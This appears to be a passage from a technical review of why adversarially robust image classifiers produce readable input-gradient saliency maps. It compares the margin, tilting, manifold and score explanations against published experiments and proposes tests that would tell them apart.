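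They also prove that accuracy does not guarantee that gradients are tangent to the data manifold. Their example is a closed curve that runs along the first coordinate for half its length and perpendicular to it for the other half, with the sign of that coordinate as the label. The classifier's gradient always points along the first coordinate, so it is tangent to the curve at about half the points and perpendicular at the rest. The classifier's boundary is also the separating plane farthest from the nearest data, so maximising the smallest margin doesn't guarantee tangency either.

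### The score view

The manifold view only restricts the directions a gradient may take, whereas the score view specifies the gradient itself. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, treat each class score as the logarithm of an unnormalised density, $p_\theta(x,i)=e^{f_i(x)}/Z$. Bayes' rule then gives back the ordinary softmax probabilities. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $x$,

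$$\nabla f_i(x)=\nabla\log p_\theta(x\mid i).$$

Every saliency map of a class score is thus the score (the gradient of the log density) of a density model implicit in the classifier. The hypothesis is that the map becomes readable when this model approximates the real distribution of images in the class.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on CIFAR-100 with score matching, a training objective that pulls the gradient towards the true score. They generated images by following each network's gradient from random inputs, then labelled them with a separate classifier. The classifier gave the intended label to 59% of the images from an ordinary network, 73% with score matching and 16% with a penalty that pushed the gradient away from the score. Score matching also made the gradients clearer, while the penalty made them noisier.

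A plain gradient penalty, however, reached 80% and gave readable gradients as well. The score-matching objective is the average of

$$\operatorname{trace}\nabla^2 f_i+\tfrac12\|\nabla f_i\|^2,$$

so the plain penalty keeps only the second term and doesn't ask the network to model the density. Srinivas and Fleuret leave the reason open. The result fits the geometric accounts at least as well as the score view, because shrinking the gradient was enough.

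*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) connects the hidden density to adversarial training through the density's energy, which is the class score with the sign reversed. An attack finds a point of high energy close to a real image, and the training step lowers the energy there. Repeating this leaves the energy low and flat around real images, which helps to explain why following a robust network's gradient from noise can produce a recognisable picture. Flatness alone explains why the gradient at a real image is small, but it does not explain what the gradient shows.

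*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) supports this account, reporting that adversarial training moves adversarial images from high-energy areas to low-energy ones, close to clean images. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the account in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, using adversarial training to make one network both a robust classifier and an image generator.

Bordt and colleagues give a condition under which the score and manifold views agree, which is that the density falls off smoothly with distance from the manifold, and in the same way for every class. The score at a point on the manifold is then tangent to the manifold. Slightly off the manifold, the score can point mostly back towards it, whatever the class. Dividing each class's density by the overall density removes this shared part. The condition fails in the Gaussian example, where the two classes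 lie near different lines.

### How much of image space a robust network assigns to a class

If robust networks have learned what natural images look like, the inputs they classify confidently might be expected to look natural as well. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested this far from any photograph. They started from uniform noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They call the set of all such inputs the network's perceptual manifold for that class, and estimate its dimension from the samples by the participation ratio,

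$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal axes. The ratio is $n$ when the variance is spread evenly over $n$ directions.

| CIFAR-10 images or inputs in one class | Dimension, out of 3,072 |
|---|---|
| Real images | about 10 |
| Confidently classified inputs, most robust networks | about 250 |
| Confidently classified inputs, ordinary network | about 3,060 |

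Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Most samples still looked like noise, including those from a network with 43% robust accuracy. Recognisable animals appeared only in samples from the most robust networks, and only for the classes with the lowest dimensions. Even then, the main directions of variation among the samples overlapped with those of real images only slightly more than expected by chance.

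Salvatore and colleagues conclude that even the most robust networks remain "exponentially misaligned" with human perception. But the dimension they measure partly reflects how far their search has to move from its starting noise, which is a kind of margin. Uniform noise has a dimension of 3,072 by this measure, so if a short step from noise is enough to reach the threshold, the samples keep nearly all of that dimension.

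The 90% confidence threshold also matters for saliency maps because it excludes many real photographs from the set that Salvatore and colleagues sampled. Robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly. A robust network's gradient could follow the data manifold at a photograph even though most of the inputs above the threshold look like noise.

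## Does alignment rise with robustness for each image, or only on average?

The margin view predicts that the farther an image lies from the decision boundary, the more closely its gradient should align with the image. The manifold and score views do not require this. Etmann and colleagues tested the prediction in the paper that proposed the margin view. They confirmed it for the median image, but on ImageNet they found no such relation among individual images.

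### The first test

Etmann and colleagues trained networks with the input-gradient penalty and varied its strength $\lambda$, so that the networks differed in robustness but not in architecture or data. For MNIST they trained 16 versions of a small network with three convolutional layers, with $\lambda$ between 10 and 180,000. Above 180,000 the networks began to degenerate. For ImageNet they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 35 epochs at seven strengths from $10^4$ to $10^7$.

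They then attacked 1,000 validation images per network in three ways. The simplest attack searches along the loss gradient until the label changes. The second is projected gradient descent with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the third is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. They also computed the linearised margin, which requires a gradient for every class. They compared medians because some attacks, especially the line search, returned extreme values.

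On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median margin for every method used to estimate the margin, and the rise appeared to be more than proportional. On MNIST, the median alignment also rose, but it levelled off at a median linearised margin of about 2.4.

The pattern reversed when single images were compared within one network. In the MNIST network that was plotted, images with larger linearised margins had clearly higher alignment. None of the ImageNet networks showed a correlation. This isn't because the linearised margin is a poor measure of robustness, since it closely tracked the Carlini–Wagner distances on the same images.

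Median margin and median alignment can rise together across networks even if the two are unrelated within every network, because a stronger penalty could raise both. Any effect of the penalty on all gradients, such as making them smoother, could produce this pattern. The identity for linear classifiers holds for each image, so a relation between medians is much weaker than what the theory derives.

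### The offset as an explanation

Etmann and colleagues traced the difference between the datasets to the offset term. Their Theorem 2 bounds the linearised margin by the binarised alignment plus the offset distance, so they measured what fraction of that bound comes from the alignment. As the networks became more robust, this fraction grew from under 0.55 to almost 0.85 on ImageNet, but on MNIST it started near 1 and then fell sharply.

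They also compared the median size of $\langle x,u\rangle$, the part of the lead that comes from the image and the gradient, with the median lead. On ImageNet this linear share rose from about 40% to almost 100%. The paper reports that rise for MNIST in one sentence, but the plot shows it for ImageNet. On MNIST the share stayed near 100% until the median linearised margin reached 2.4, then quickly fell below 50%.

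These shares explain the shapes of the two curves, because the binarised alignment is roughly the linear share multiplied by the margin. The MNIST curve can go flat while robustness keeps growing, since a margin of 2.4 with a share of 100% and a margin of 4.8 with a share of 50% both give an alignment of 2.4. On ImageNet both factors rise, and the change in share from 40% to 100% would by itself multiply the alignment by 2.5.

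Much of the ImageNet trend comes from a shrinking offset rather than a growing margin. The shrinking offset is consistent with the theorems but doesn't follow from them. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty pushes a very nonlinear ImageNet network towards linearity, whereas the shallow MNIST network was already nearly linear and needed larger constant terms to satisfy the penalty. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and they had only one architecture and one training method per dataset.

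### Alignment without its sign

The median alignment does not show the sign of the inner product. For ImageNet, Etmann and colleagues report that the signed product $\langle x,\hat v\rangle$, where $\hat v$ is the unit gradient of the top score, has a median of about zero, so about half of the gradients point away from their images.

They also point out that if the signed values have a median of zero, the median of their absolute values measures their spread. For normally distributed values with standard deviation $s$, that median is $0.67s$, so doubling the spread doubles the median alignment even though half of the gradients still point away from the image. The rising ImageNet curve reflects a widening spread, with no sign of a shift towards the image.

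The spread can widen even if the gradient has nothing to do with the particular image. Take images of two neighbouring pixels, $(t,\,t+e)$, measured from average brightness. Let $t$ and $e$ be independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, so that the pixels are nearly equal, as neighbours in photographs usually are. Suppose the network has the same gradient at every image:

- If the gradient is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, a fine contrast, the median alignment is 0.05.
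- If it is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, a smooth patch, the median alignment is 0.95.

The alignment has risen twentyfold, yet the map is the same for every input and the signed product has a median of zero in both cases. The gradient has only moved from a direction in which images hardly vary to one in which they vary a lot, which is what robust training does according to the boundary-tilting view. A simple control would be to measure each image's alignment with the gradient computed at some other image. If that rose just as much, the trend would show only smoother gradients. Etmann and colleagues don't report this control.

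The sign of the product also depends on which pixel value is defined as zero. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel, and adjusting the first layer to compensate, leaves the classifier unchanged but shifts the product by $c$ times the sum of the gradient's entries. Etmann and colleagues warn that shifting or normalising the images changes the alignment.

The theory concerns the gradient of the lead, $u$, not the gradient of the top score. The lead of the predicted class is positive and equals $\langle x,u\rangle+\beta$, so $u$ can point away from an image only if the offset $\beta$ is larger in magnitude than the product. Where the alignment supplies more than half of the bound, $u$ must therefore point towards the image. The alignment's share is almost 0.85 in the most robust ImageNet networks, so this should be the usual case there, and the binarised alignment should also track the linearised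 margin from image to image. That is hard to reconcile with Etmann and colleagues' statement that their observations "also hold well for the binarized alignment", unless the offset varies so much between images that the shares are a poor guide to single ones. Signed alignment values computed from the lead's gradient would resolve the question.

The evidence supports only a fairly modest version of the claim that the gradient comes to resemble the image. As the ImageNet networks become more robust, the gradient of the top score becomes less nearly perpendicular to the image, but their alignment can be positive or negative. This doesn't show that the gradient becomes a copy of the image, or that the maps are illegible, since a negative of the image or a relief of its edges would still be readable.

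A later measure of alignment also ignores sign. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* averages the absolute cosine between the input and the Jacobian's top singular vector, whose sign is arbitrary, so the score is the same whether the vector resembles the image or its negative.

### Repeating the test with adversarial training

The closest replication is by Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*. They used adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations instead of a gradient penalty, mostly with ResNet-18 networks, and trained each kind of network five times. They measured the absolute cosine between the image and the gradient of the top score.

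They also proposed a signed alternative, which compares the gradient with the direction from the image to the nearest member of the closest other class. The reason for choosing this direction is a short calculation. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be images of two classes, let the classifier be affine around both with the same boundary between them, and let $w$ be the gradient of class $j$'s lead over class $i$. Counting the margin of a misclassified image as negative, the two margins are

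$$\rho(x_i)=-\frac{\langle w,x_i\rangle+b}{\|w\|},\qquad \rho(x_j)=\frac{\langle w,x_j\rangle+b}{\|w\|},$$

and their sum is

$$\rho(x_i)+\rho(x_j)=\frac{\langle x_j-x_i,\,w\rangle}{\|w\|}=\|x_j-x_i\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the line from one image to the other. The offset $b$ cancels, so the term that spoils the relation between margin and alignment in ordinary networks is gone.

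The formula works well where its assumptions hold. For two classes on concentric spheres 0.3 apart in 500 dimensions, it predicts that the average margin is 0.15 times the cosine. The measured ratio of average margin to cosine was between 0.148 and 0.151, with and without robust training.

For real images, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had to estimate the nearest member of the other class with a generative network. In tests on artificial data where they knew the right direction, the cosine between the estimated and right directions was between 0.66 and 0.89. The table gives their results before and after adversarial training. The fourth column, which is not from their paper, gives the average absolute cosine for a random direction. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so perturbation lengths are twice what they would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

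| Images | Perturbation length that brings accuracy down to 50% | Absolute cosine with the image | Random direction | Signed cosine towards the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.19 → 4.32 | 0.038 → 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.075 → 0.181 |
| MNIST, only 3s and 5s | 2.36 → 4.20 | 0.013 → 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.171 → 0.345 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.73 → 4.97 | 0.002 → 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.016 → 0.081 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 → 0.77 | 0.008 → 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.008 → 0.041 |

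On CIFAR-10 the absolute cosine was almost four times as high for the robust network as for the ordinary one, so the average trend isn't limited to gradient penalties. The ordinary network's gradient was less aligned with the image than a random direction, which makes sense if the gradient lies mainly in directions where photographs hardly vary. The robust network's gradient was only about twice as aligned as a random direction, but the network was trained on small perturbations, about 1.3/255 on the usual scale, where 8/255 is common for CIFAR-10.

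On MNIST, the networks withstood perturbations twice as large after adversarial training, but the cosine between the gradient and the image hardly changed. For the gradient of the lead, which is the one in the theory, the cosine fell from 0.036 to 0.030. These changes in cosine are no bigger than the variation between runs. MNIST is an awkward test on this pixel scale because black is −1, so the empty background accounts for most of a digit's squared length. Still, the signed cosine towards the other class more than doubled on the same networks.

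Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues then trained networks with six or seven different perturbation budgets per dataset and correlated alignment with robustness across them. For the absolute cosine with the image, the correlation was 0.994 on CIFAR-10, 0.66 on the X-rays, 0.59 on the 3s and 5s, and only 0.19 on the whole of MNIST. For the signed cosine towards the other class, it was 0.996 on CIFAR-10, 0.28 on the X-rays, 0.86 on the 3s and 5s, and 0.90 on the whole of MNIST. The signed measure thus correlates more strongly with robustness on digits and less strongly on X-rays, where the generated changes were small and most patients were close to the diagnostic threshold. The nearly perfect CIFAR-10 correlations may not extend to much stronger training, since the perceptual similarity measured by Srinivas and colleagues peaks and then falls.

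All of these correlations are across networks. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues did compare the linearised margin with the length of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation for individual images. The two agreed closely for only a minority of datasets and training methods, and the agreement was weaker than Etmann and colleagues had found. An image-by-image test on adversarially trained networks would therefore have to measure the margin with attacks.

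Other follow-ups judged the maps by eye. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, trained a CIFAR-10 encoder without labels to preserve information about its input under the worst small perturbation. The gradients of this objective looked less noisy and closer to the images than those of an ordinary encoder, but Zhu and colleagues reported no measurements of alignment. The encoder has no classes, and so no decision boundary from which to measure a margin, which makes it an interesting case for the margin view.

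### Comparing outlines

If people mostly recognise edges in a robust gradient, an inner product with the raw pixels is the wrong measure. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared outlines directly. They take the gradient of the loss for the model's own prediction, keep only the sign of each entry (in some settings after discarding the smallest entries), and convert the result to a grey image. They smooth this image and the photograph in the same way, mark the strongest edges in each, and score how well the two sets of edges match. A picture and its negative have edges in the same places, so the score hardly depends on whether the gradient points towards the photograph or away from it.

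They applied the score to 38 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models that answer questions about pictures. For each pair of comparable models, they checked whether the one with the higher score also withstood a 50-step attack better. Using ten photographs of faces or places unrelated to the models' tasks, the score ranked 83.7% of pairs correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. The linearised margin, computed on the same photographs, ranked 74.3% correctly.

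When Wang and colleagues shuffled the positions of the gradient's entries, agreement dropped to 62.1%, so much of the information is in the gradient's layout. Some of it is elsewhere, because for classifiers tested against Euclidean attacks on photographs of faces, agreement only fell from 96.9% to 88.8% after shuffling. Agreement also varied with architecture. Even with settings chosen to suit each group, it was between 78% and 91% among plain vision transformers, whose gradients tend to break up into patches, compared with 98% to 100% among convolutional networks.

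Agreement reached 78.3% with just a single photograph, so the more robust of two models usually has the gradient whose outlines better fit a given image. In this sense, resemblance rises with robustness for individual images, and it does so over a far wider range of models than in 2019.

The ImageNet results went against the margin view on a separate question, whether alignment also rises with robustness from one image to another within the same network. Wang and colleagues rank models and don't compare each photograph's score with its margin. No published study appears to have repeated the image-by-image test on ImageNet with adversarially trained networks, or to have reported signed cosines for the lead there.

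## Where the views predict different gradients

Every view expects a robust network's gradient to look less noisy than an ordinary network's, so a readable saliency map can't by itself decide between them. They disagree about what the map should show:

| View | What the gradient at an image should show | Depends on which pixel value counts as zero? | Parts of the image that don't affect the label | Very strong robustness |
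|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin identity | The image, if the offset is small | Yes | Can appear | Alignment rises as long as the margin does |
| Boundary tilting and linear models | The difference between the class means | No | Fade | Map approaches the difference of the means |
| Lipschitz | The image minus the nearest boundary point | No | Appear only if the shortest path to the boundary changes them | No separate prediction |
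| Normal alignment | The training image | Yes | Copied | Copying remains optimal |
| Data manifold | A change that natural images undergo | No | Vanish, in the signal-manifold version | Map gets worse once accuracy falls |
| Score | The direction in which the class becomes more probable | No | Present in the map of a class score, absent from the map of a probability | Map gets worse once accuracy falls |

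The table assumes Euclidean perturbations, since other distances give different maps even for the same data.

### Moving the origin

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, describe a change to the inputs that makes no difference to a network. Add a constant vector $m$ to every input, and subtract $w^\top m$ from the bias of each first-layer unit with weights $w$. The unit then receives

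$$w^\top(x+m)+b-w^\top m=w^\top x+b,$$

exactly as before. Every score, label, margin and gradient stays the same, but the inner product of the input with the gradient changes.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" tested a three-layer MNIST network with pixels coded first from 0 to 1 and then from −1 to 0, which shifts every pixel by the same constant. The gradients were identical, but the pictures made by multiplying each pixel by its gradient entry differed. The entries of such a picture add up to the inner product used in the alignment. Shifting the pixels by a patterned constant instead of a uniform one could make checkered boxes appear in the explanation of a digit.

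The effect can reverse a comparison between a robust and a fragile classifier. For example, suppose the two-pixel image is again $(3,4)$, the robust weights are $(3,4)$ and the fragile weights are $(-3.7,\,3.4)$. Subtracting the average brightness of 3.5 from both pixels gives $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. The corrected biases are 24.5 for the robust classifier and −1.05 for the fragile one.

| Classifier | Margin, before and after | Cosine with the image before | Cosine with the image after |
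|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, weights (3, 4) | 5 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Fragile, weights (−3.7, 3.4) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The robust gradient is a perfect copy of the image when pixels are coded with black as zero, but the fragile gradient is the perfect copy when average brightness is zero. Changing the coding doesn't change either classifier as a function of the photograph, or what a person would see in the two gradients. Resemblance to the image, measured by an inner product, therefore depends on the pixel coding as well as the classifier. Since what people recognise in a gradient can't depend on the coding, it can't be the alignment.

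The margin identity remains true, because moving the origin gives the classifier an offset. For any reference image $o$, the linearised margin is

$$\tilde\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x-o,\,u\rangle+L(o)|}{\|u\|},$$

where $u$ is the gradient of the lead and $L(o)$ is the value at $o$ of the tangent to the lead at $x$. The offset disappears if $o$ lies on the linearised boundary. A black image is such a point for a bias-free ReLU network, whose scores all tie at zero there, but usually not for a network with biases. To make the claim independent of the coding, we can choose the nearest point on the linearised boundary as the reference. The gradient then lies exactly along the image minus that point, which is the prediction of the Lipschitz view.

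Training a new network on the shifted images may give a different result from correcting the biases of an old one, because weight decay that includes the biases favours solutions that depend on where zero is. The normal-alignment theorem's joint limit on the Jacobian and the offset does the same. A decisive test would be to train two robust, bias-free networks on MNIST, one with black as 0 and white as 1, and the other with these values swapped. Normal alignment predicts a gradient of zero on the black background in the first network and on the white strokes in the second. The tilting, manifold and score views predict the same map from both. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

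### Black pixels

Etmann and colleagues point out that if black pixels have the value zero, nonzero saliency at those pixels affects the alignment only by increasing the gradient's norm.

In a bias-free linear classifier, a nonzero gradient at a black pixel lowers the margin because it lengthens the gradient without changing the score. At the three-pixel image $(3,4,0)$, the gradient $(3,4,0)$ gives a margin of 5, while $(3,4,-12)$ gives $25/13$, or about 1.9. For this image alone, the gradient that gives the largest margin is zero wherever the image is black, so the saliency map is blank there.

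Adding another class changes the answer. Suppose its typical member is $(3,4,12)$, which has ink where the first image has none, as an 8 has ink in the gap on the left of a 3. The boundary halfway between the two images has the gradient $(0,0,-1)$ and a margin of 6. This gradient is nonzero only at the pixel that is black in the first image, so it has zero alignment with that image. Without a bias, the largest margin a classifier can give both images is about 3.8, and its gradient still has a large negative entry at the black pixel.

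A view based on a single image predicts a gradient that is blank on the background, whereas the tilting and Lipschitz views predict marks where the other class would have ink. The results of Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues favour the second prediction. Adversarial training on MNIST more than doubled the gradient's cosine similarity with the direction towards the other class, but barely changed its cosine similarity with the image. However, they coded black as −1, so background pixels still contributed to the inner product with the image. A direct test would measure how much of a robust gradient's squared length lies on black pixels, and whether its entries there are negative where the runner-up class usually has ink. This measurement seems to be missing from the literature.

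### Irrelevant parts of the image

A gradient that copied the image would include its distractors, which are the parts that carry no information about the label. The signal-manifold view of Srinivas and colleagues instead predicts that distractors vanish from the saliency map.

They tested this by adding the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor, then comparing how strongly a ResNet-18 responded to noise on the digit alone and on the letter alone. If the gradient were a copy of the image, the average squared response to weak noise in a region would be proportional to the squared pixel values there, so noise on the letter would have the same effect as noise on a digit with as much ink. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network, whose gradients were also readable.

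This is evidence against exact copying, but it doesn't support the manifold view in particular. The letter is equally common in every class, so the class means are equal there, and the tilting view also predicts a blank.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli designed a harder test using a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block contains a 0 or a 1, which determines the label, and the other contains the same square patch of lines in every image. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the patch changed almost none of their predictions.

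The gradients of ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both the digit and the uninformative block. When networks were trained against Euclidean perturbations, with a budget of 2 for a ResNet-18 and 4 for a fully connected network, their gradients highlighted the digit and left the uninformative block almost blank. Serrurier and colleagues later measured a much smaller share of large gradient entries in the uninformative block, which agrees with this result.

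Shah and colleagues attribute the marks on the patch to "feature leakage", meaning that the gradient also shows where the informative digit would be in other images. When they always put the digit on top, the gradients of ordinary networks left the patch blank as well. These networks had learned the digit's position along with the digit, and their accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom.

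BlockMNIST separates two predictions that the letter experiment could not separate. Since the digit is equally often in either block, the difference between the class means shows a 0 minus a 1, at half strength, in both blocks. A gradient along this direction would leak into the patch, as ordinary networks' gradients do. Robust training thus moved the gradient away from the class-mean direction, which contradicts the simplest version of the tilting view. It also moved the gradient away from a copy of the whole image.

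The margin explains this without a model of the data distribution. Applying the same weights to both blocks makes the gradient $\sqrt2$ times as long, but only the block with the digit helps to distinguish the classes. If the network can switch its weights with the digit's position, confining the gradient to that block raises the margin by a factor of about $\sqrt2$.

A smaller problem from the same paper makes this reasoning exact. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label of $\pm1$, and the other nine are zero. A linear classifier with equal weights on the five informative coordinates withstands changes of up to $1/5=0.2$ per coordinate, and no linear classifier does better on all inputs. Two inputs with different labels can be as little as 1 apart in their largest coordinate difference, so the best possible margin is 0.5. Shah and colleagues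 trained a network with one hidden layer to withstand changes of 0.35, which is impossible with the same averaged gradient at every input. The robust network's gradient highlighted only the coordinate that carried the label in that input, while the ordinary network's gradient highlighted all five.

They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks of this type, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient is equally long on every informative block. "Margin" here means the score margin for a given size of weights, so maximising it can leave the input-space margin small. For adversarial training, they conjectured the form of the solution and proved that a network of that form marks the right coordinate. The conjecture can't be right as written for perturbation budgets near 0.5. With five informative coordinates, a change of 0.4 brings the proposed network's score to zero, whereas a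 network with units that switch on at 0.5 would withstand any change smaller than 0.5. The gradient of this second network would also mark only the right coordinate, so the conclusion about the saliency map still holds.

The distractors in photographs aren't known in advance, so Shah and colleagues ranked each image's pixels by gradient magnitude. They kept either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels, blanked the rest, and trained new networks on the results. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels produced more accurate networks whenever fewer than about 40% of pixels were kept. For robust ResNets, the highest-ranked pixels produced more accurate networks, and allowing larger perturbations in adversarial training widened the gap. This is at least consistent with distractors fading from robust networks' saliency maps of real photographs.

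The prediction that distractors vanish has an exception, which could distinguish the views. A linear model can give weight to a pixel uncorrelated with the label, although Srinivas and colleagues argue that it gives such pixels none. Suppose one pixel is $x_1=y+n$, where $y$ is the label and $n$ is the lighting, and another is $x_2=n$, a patch of plain wall. The wall is independent of the label, yet $x_1-x_2=y$, so the most accurate weights are $(1,-1)$, which use the wall to subtract the lighting. The theorem about the best classifier requires the distractor to be independent of the rest of the image within each class, as well as of the label.

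If the lighting has variance 1, the robust linear weights are proportional to $(1+\lambda,\,-1)$. The wall's relative weight fades gradually as robustness grows, from 1 to 0.5 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.2 at $\lambda=4$. An informative experiment would add a patch of this kind to MNIST, let the same simulated lighting vary both digit and patch, and train networks with a range of budgets. The signal-manifold hypothesis, as stated, predicts that the patch will be blank in any readable saliency map, while the linear theory predicts that it will have the opposite sign to the digit and fade as the budget grows. The existing tests can't show which is right because their distractors didn't help in reading the digit.

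### The class mean or the image's own cluster

A class can consist of several clusters, such as photographs of dogs from the front and from the side, and the class mean may resemble none of them. BlockMNIST is a simple example, since the digit can appear in either of two positions.

Suppose there are $k$ clusters, half in each class, whose centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are perpendicular and have length $R$. The nearest-centroid classifier has the weight vector $z$ that adds the centres of one class and subtracts those of the other. The length of $z$ is $R\sqrt k$. At the centre $\mu_1$, its margin is

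$$\frac{|\langle\mu_1,z\rangle|}{\|z\|}=\frac{R^2}{R\sqrt k}=\frac{R}{\sqrt k}.$$

A weight vector along $\mu_1$ alone would give a margin of $R$ at the same point, $\sqrt k$ times as much. A classifier that also has to label the other clusters can't reach $R$, because the centres are $R\sqrt2$ apart and their margins can't all exceed $R/\sqrt2$. Assigning each input to its nearest cluster achieves $R/\sqrt2$. This equals the nearest-centroid margin when each class has one cluster, and is about 2.2 times as large when there are ten clusters.

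Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network learns the average of the cluster centres in a class, even though learning each cluster separately would be more robust. The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, with perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$ and Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. When training starts from small weights, each hidden unit's weight vector converges to nearly the sum of the cluster centres in one class. The network classifies almost all clean inputs correctly, but a perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes almost every label. A network with one unit per cluster would withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

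They also proved that training on the cluster labels, then merging the predictions into two classes, produces the more robust network. The extra labels don't guarantee this outcome by themselves. Gradient descent happens to avoid another network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but is as fragile as the first. In that network, each unit's weights also include the sum of all the cluster centres in its class.

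The proof requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, but the same pattern appeared in a simulation with only ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. The cluster centres there have length 55, so the averaged network has a margin of about 17.5 at each centre, while the best possible margin is about 39. Li and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. In both cases, networks trained with all ten labels withstood attacks better than networks trained with two.

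These results limit the claim that the nearest-centroid direction is the most robust. That direction maximises the average margin among linear classifiers, whatever the shape of the classes, but a nonlinear classifier can do better by using a different direction in each cluster. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* objects to the claim for a different reason, citing Ilyas and colleagues' remark that it fails beyond two dimensions. For two Gaussian classes, however, the direction of the robust linear classifier never moves away from the difference of the means as the perturbation budget grows, in any number of dimensions, so having several clusters per class is the more serious problem for the claim.

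However, feature averaging doesn't explain the noise in ordinary saliency maps. An average of cluster centres would look like a blend of typical images, but ordinary networks' maps for photographs look nothing like that. The paper's CIFAR-10 measurements of averaging also cover only the last two layers of a network, on top of features learned earlier, so they don't show what the gradient with respect to the pixels looks like.

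Li and colleagues did not study adversarial training, but their simulated data would suit a direct test of three geometric predictions. Each input is its cluster centre plus noise of about the same length, so the cosine between an input and its centre is about 0.71. The correct class's gradient will have a cosine of 1 with the input if it points along that input, about 0.71 if it points along the input's cluster centre, and 0.32 if it points along the average of the five centres in the class. Adversarial training with a budget of 25, which is more than a network that averages the centres can withstand, should rule out the average. The measured cosine would then show whether the gradient follows the cluster centre or the individual input.

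For photographs, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) defines three suitable directions to compare, which run from the image towards a fixed member of another class, that class's mean, or the image's nearest neighbour in that class. The paper uses these directions as training targets, but they could also be compared with the gradients of adversarially trained networks. Because all three subtract the same image, a gradient that was merely a negative of the image could score well on each. A fair comparison would first remove each direction's component along the image.

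### Very strong robustness

Only the manifold and score views predict that too much robustness should make saliency maps less readable. Consistent with this, Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradient's similarity to the score peaks at moderate robustness, then falls along with accuracy. The margin identity gives no reason to expect this decline while the margin keeps growing.

But a linear model without any manifold produces the same rise and fall. In the earlier example of a visible shape and a faint texture, the robust weight vector can be compared with the difference between the class scores after adding pixel noise of variance 0.1. The cosine between them is 0.74 without robustness, 0.80 at $\lambda=0.01$, 1 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.81 at $\lambda=1$. It falls at the end because the robust vector keeps moving towards the difference of the means while the noise level used for the comparison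 stays fixed. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues also used a single noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Repeating the comparison at many noise levels would show which explanation applies. If the linear account also holds for networks, the gradients of the most robust networks should match the score of noisier images and continue to approach a difference between class averages, at least within clusters. If excessive robustness destroys the gradients' relation to the data, their similarity to the score should fall at every noise level. The published curves don't distinguish these outcomes.

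### More training data

Normal alignment makes the clearest prediction about training set size, which is that copying should weaken as the data become denser. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* reports this decline with augmentation, and more alignment in larger networks. The score view suggests that more images should help a network approximate the true distribution, which would make its gradients more readable. The tilting view also predicts more readable gradients where the tilt comes from overfitting.

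These predictions are compatible, because a gradient can copy its input less and still show more of what matters in it. Telling them apart requires comparing training images with new ones. In the simulated clusters, two training inputs from opposite classes are typically 111 apart, so a network that memorised each input could have margins of up to 55 on its training set, while one that followed the cluster centres would have margins of about 39. Fitting the training set as robustly as possible therefore favours copying, but the larger margin may not extend to new inputs.

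The experiment for photographs would involve adversarially training the same network on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. It would measure the cosine between each gradient and its image, with the average image subtracted from the latter, and the share of the gradient that lies in the estimated tangent space. Normal alignment predicts a higher cosine on training images than on unseen ones, with the gap closing as the training set grows. The manifold and score views give no reason to expect such a gap, and would predict that the tangent share on unseen images rises with more data. The published experiments on augmentation measured only alignment with the training images.

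### Data without a manifold

The manifold view makes no prediction when the data don't lie on a manifold, as in modular addition. Each input is a pair of whole numbers with nothing between one pair and the next, so there is no tangent space. The score (the gradient of the log data density) is also undefined unless we first add noise to the inputs. The geometric views still apply because they need only a distance and a differentiable classifier.

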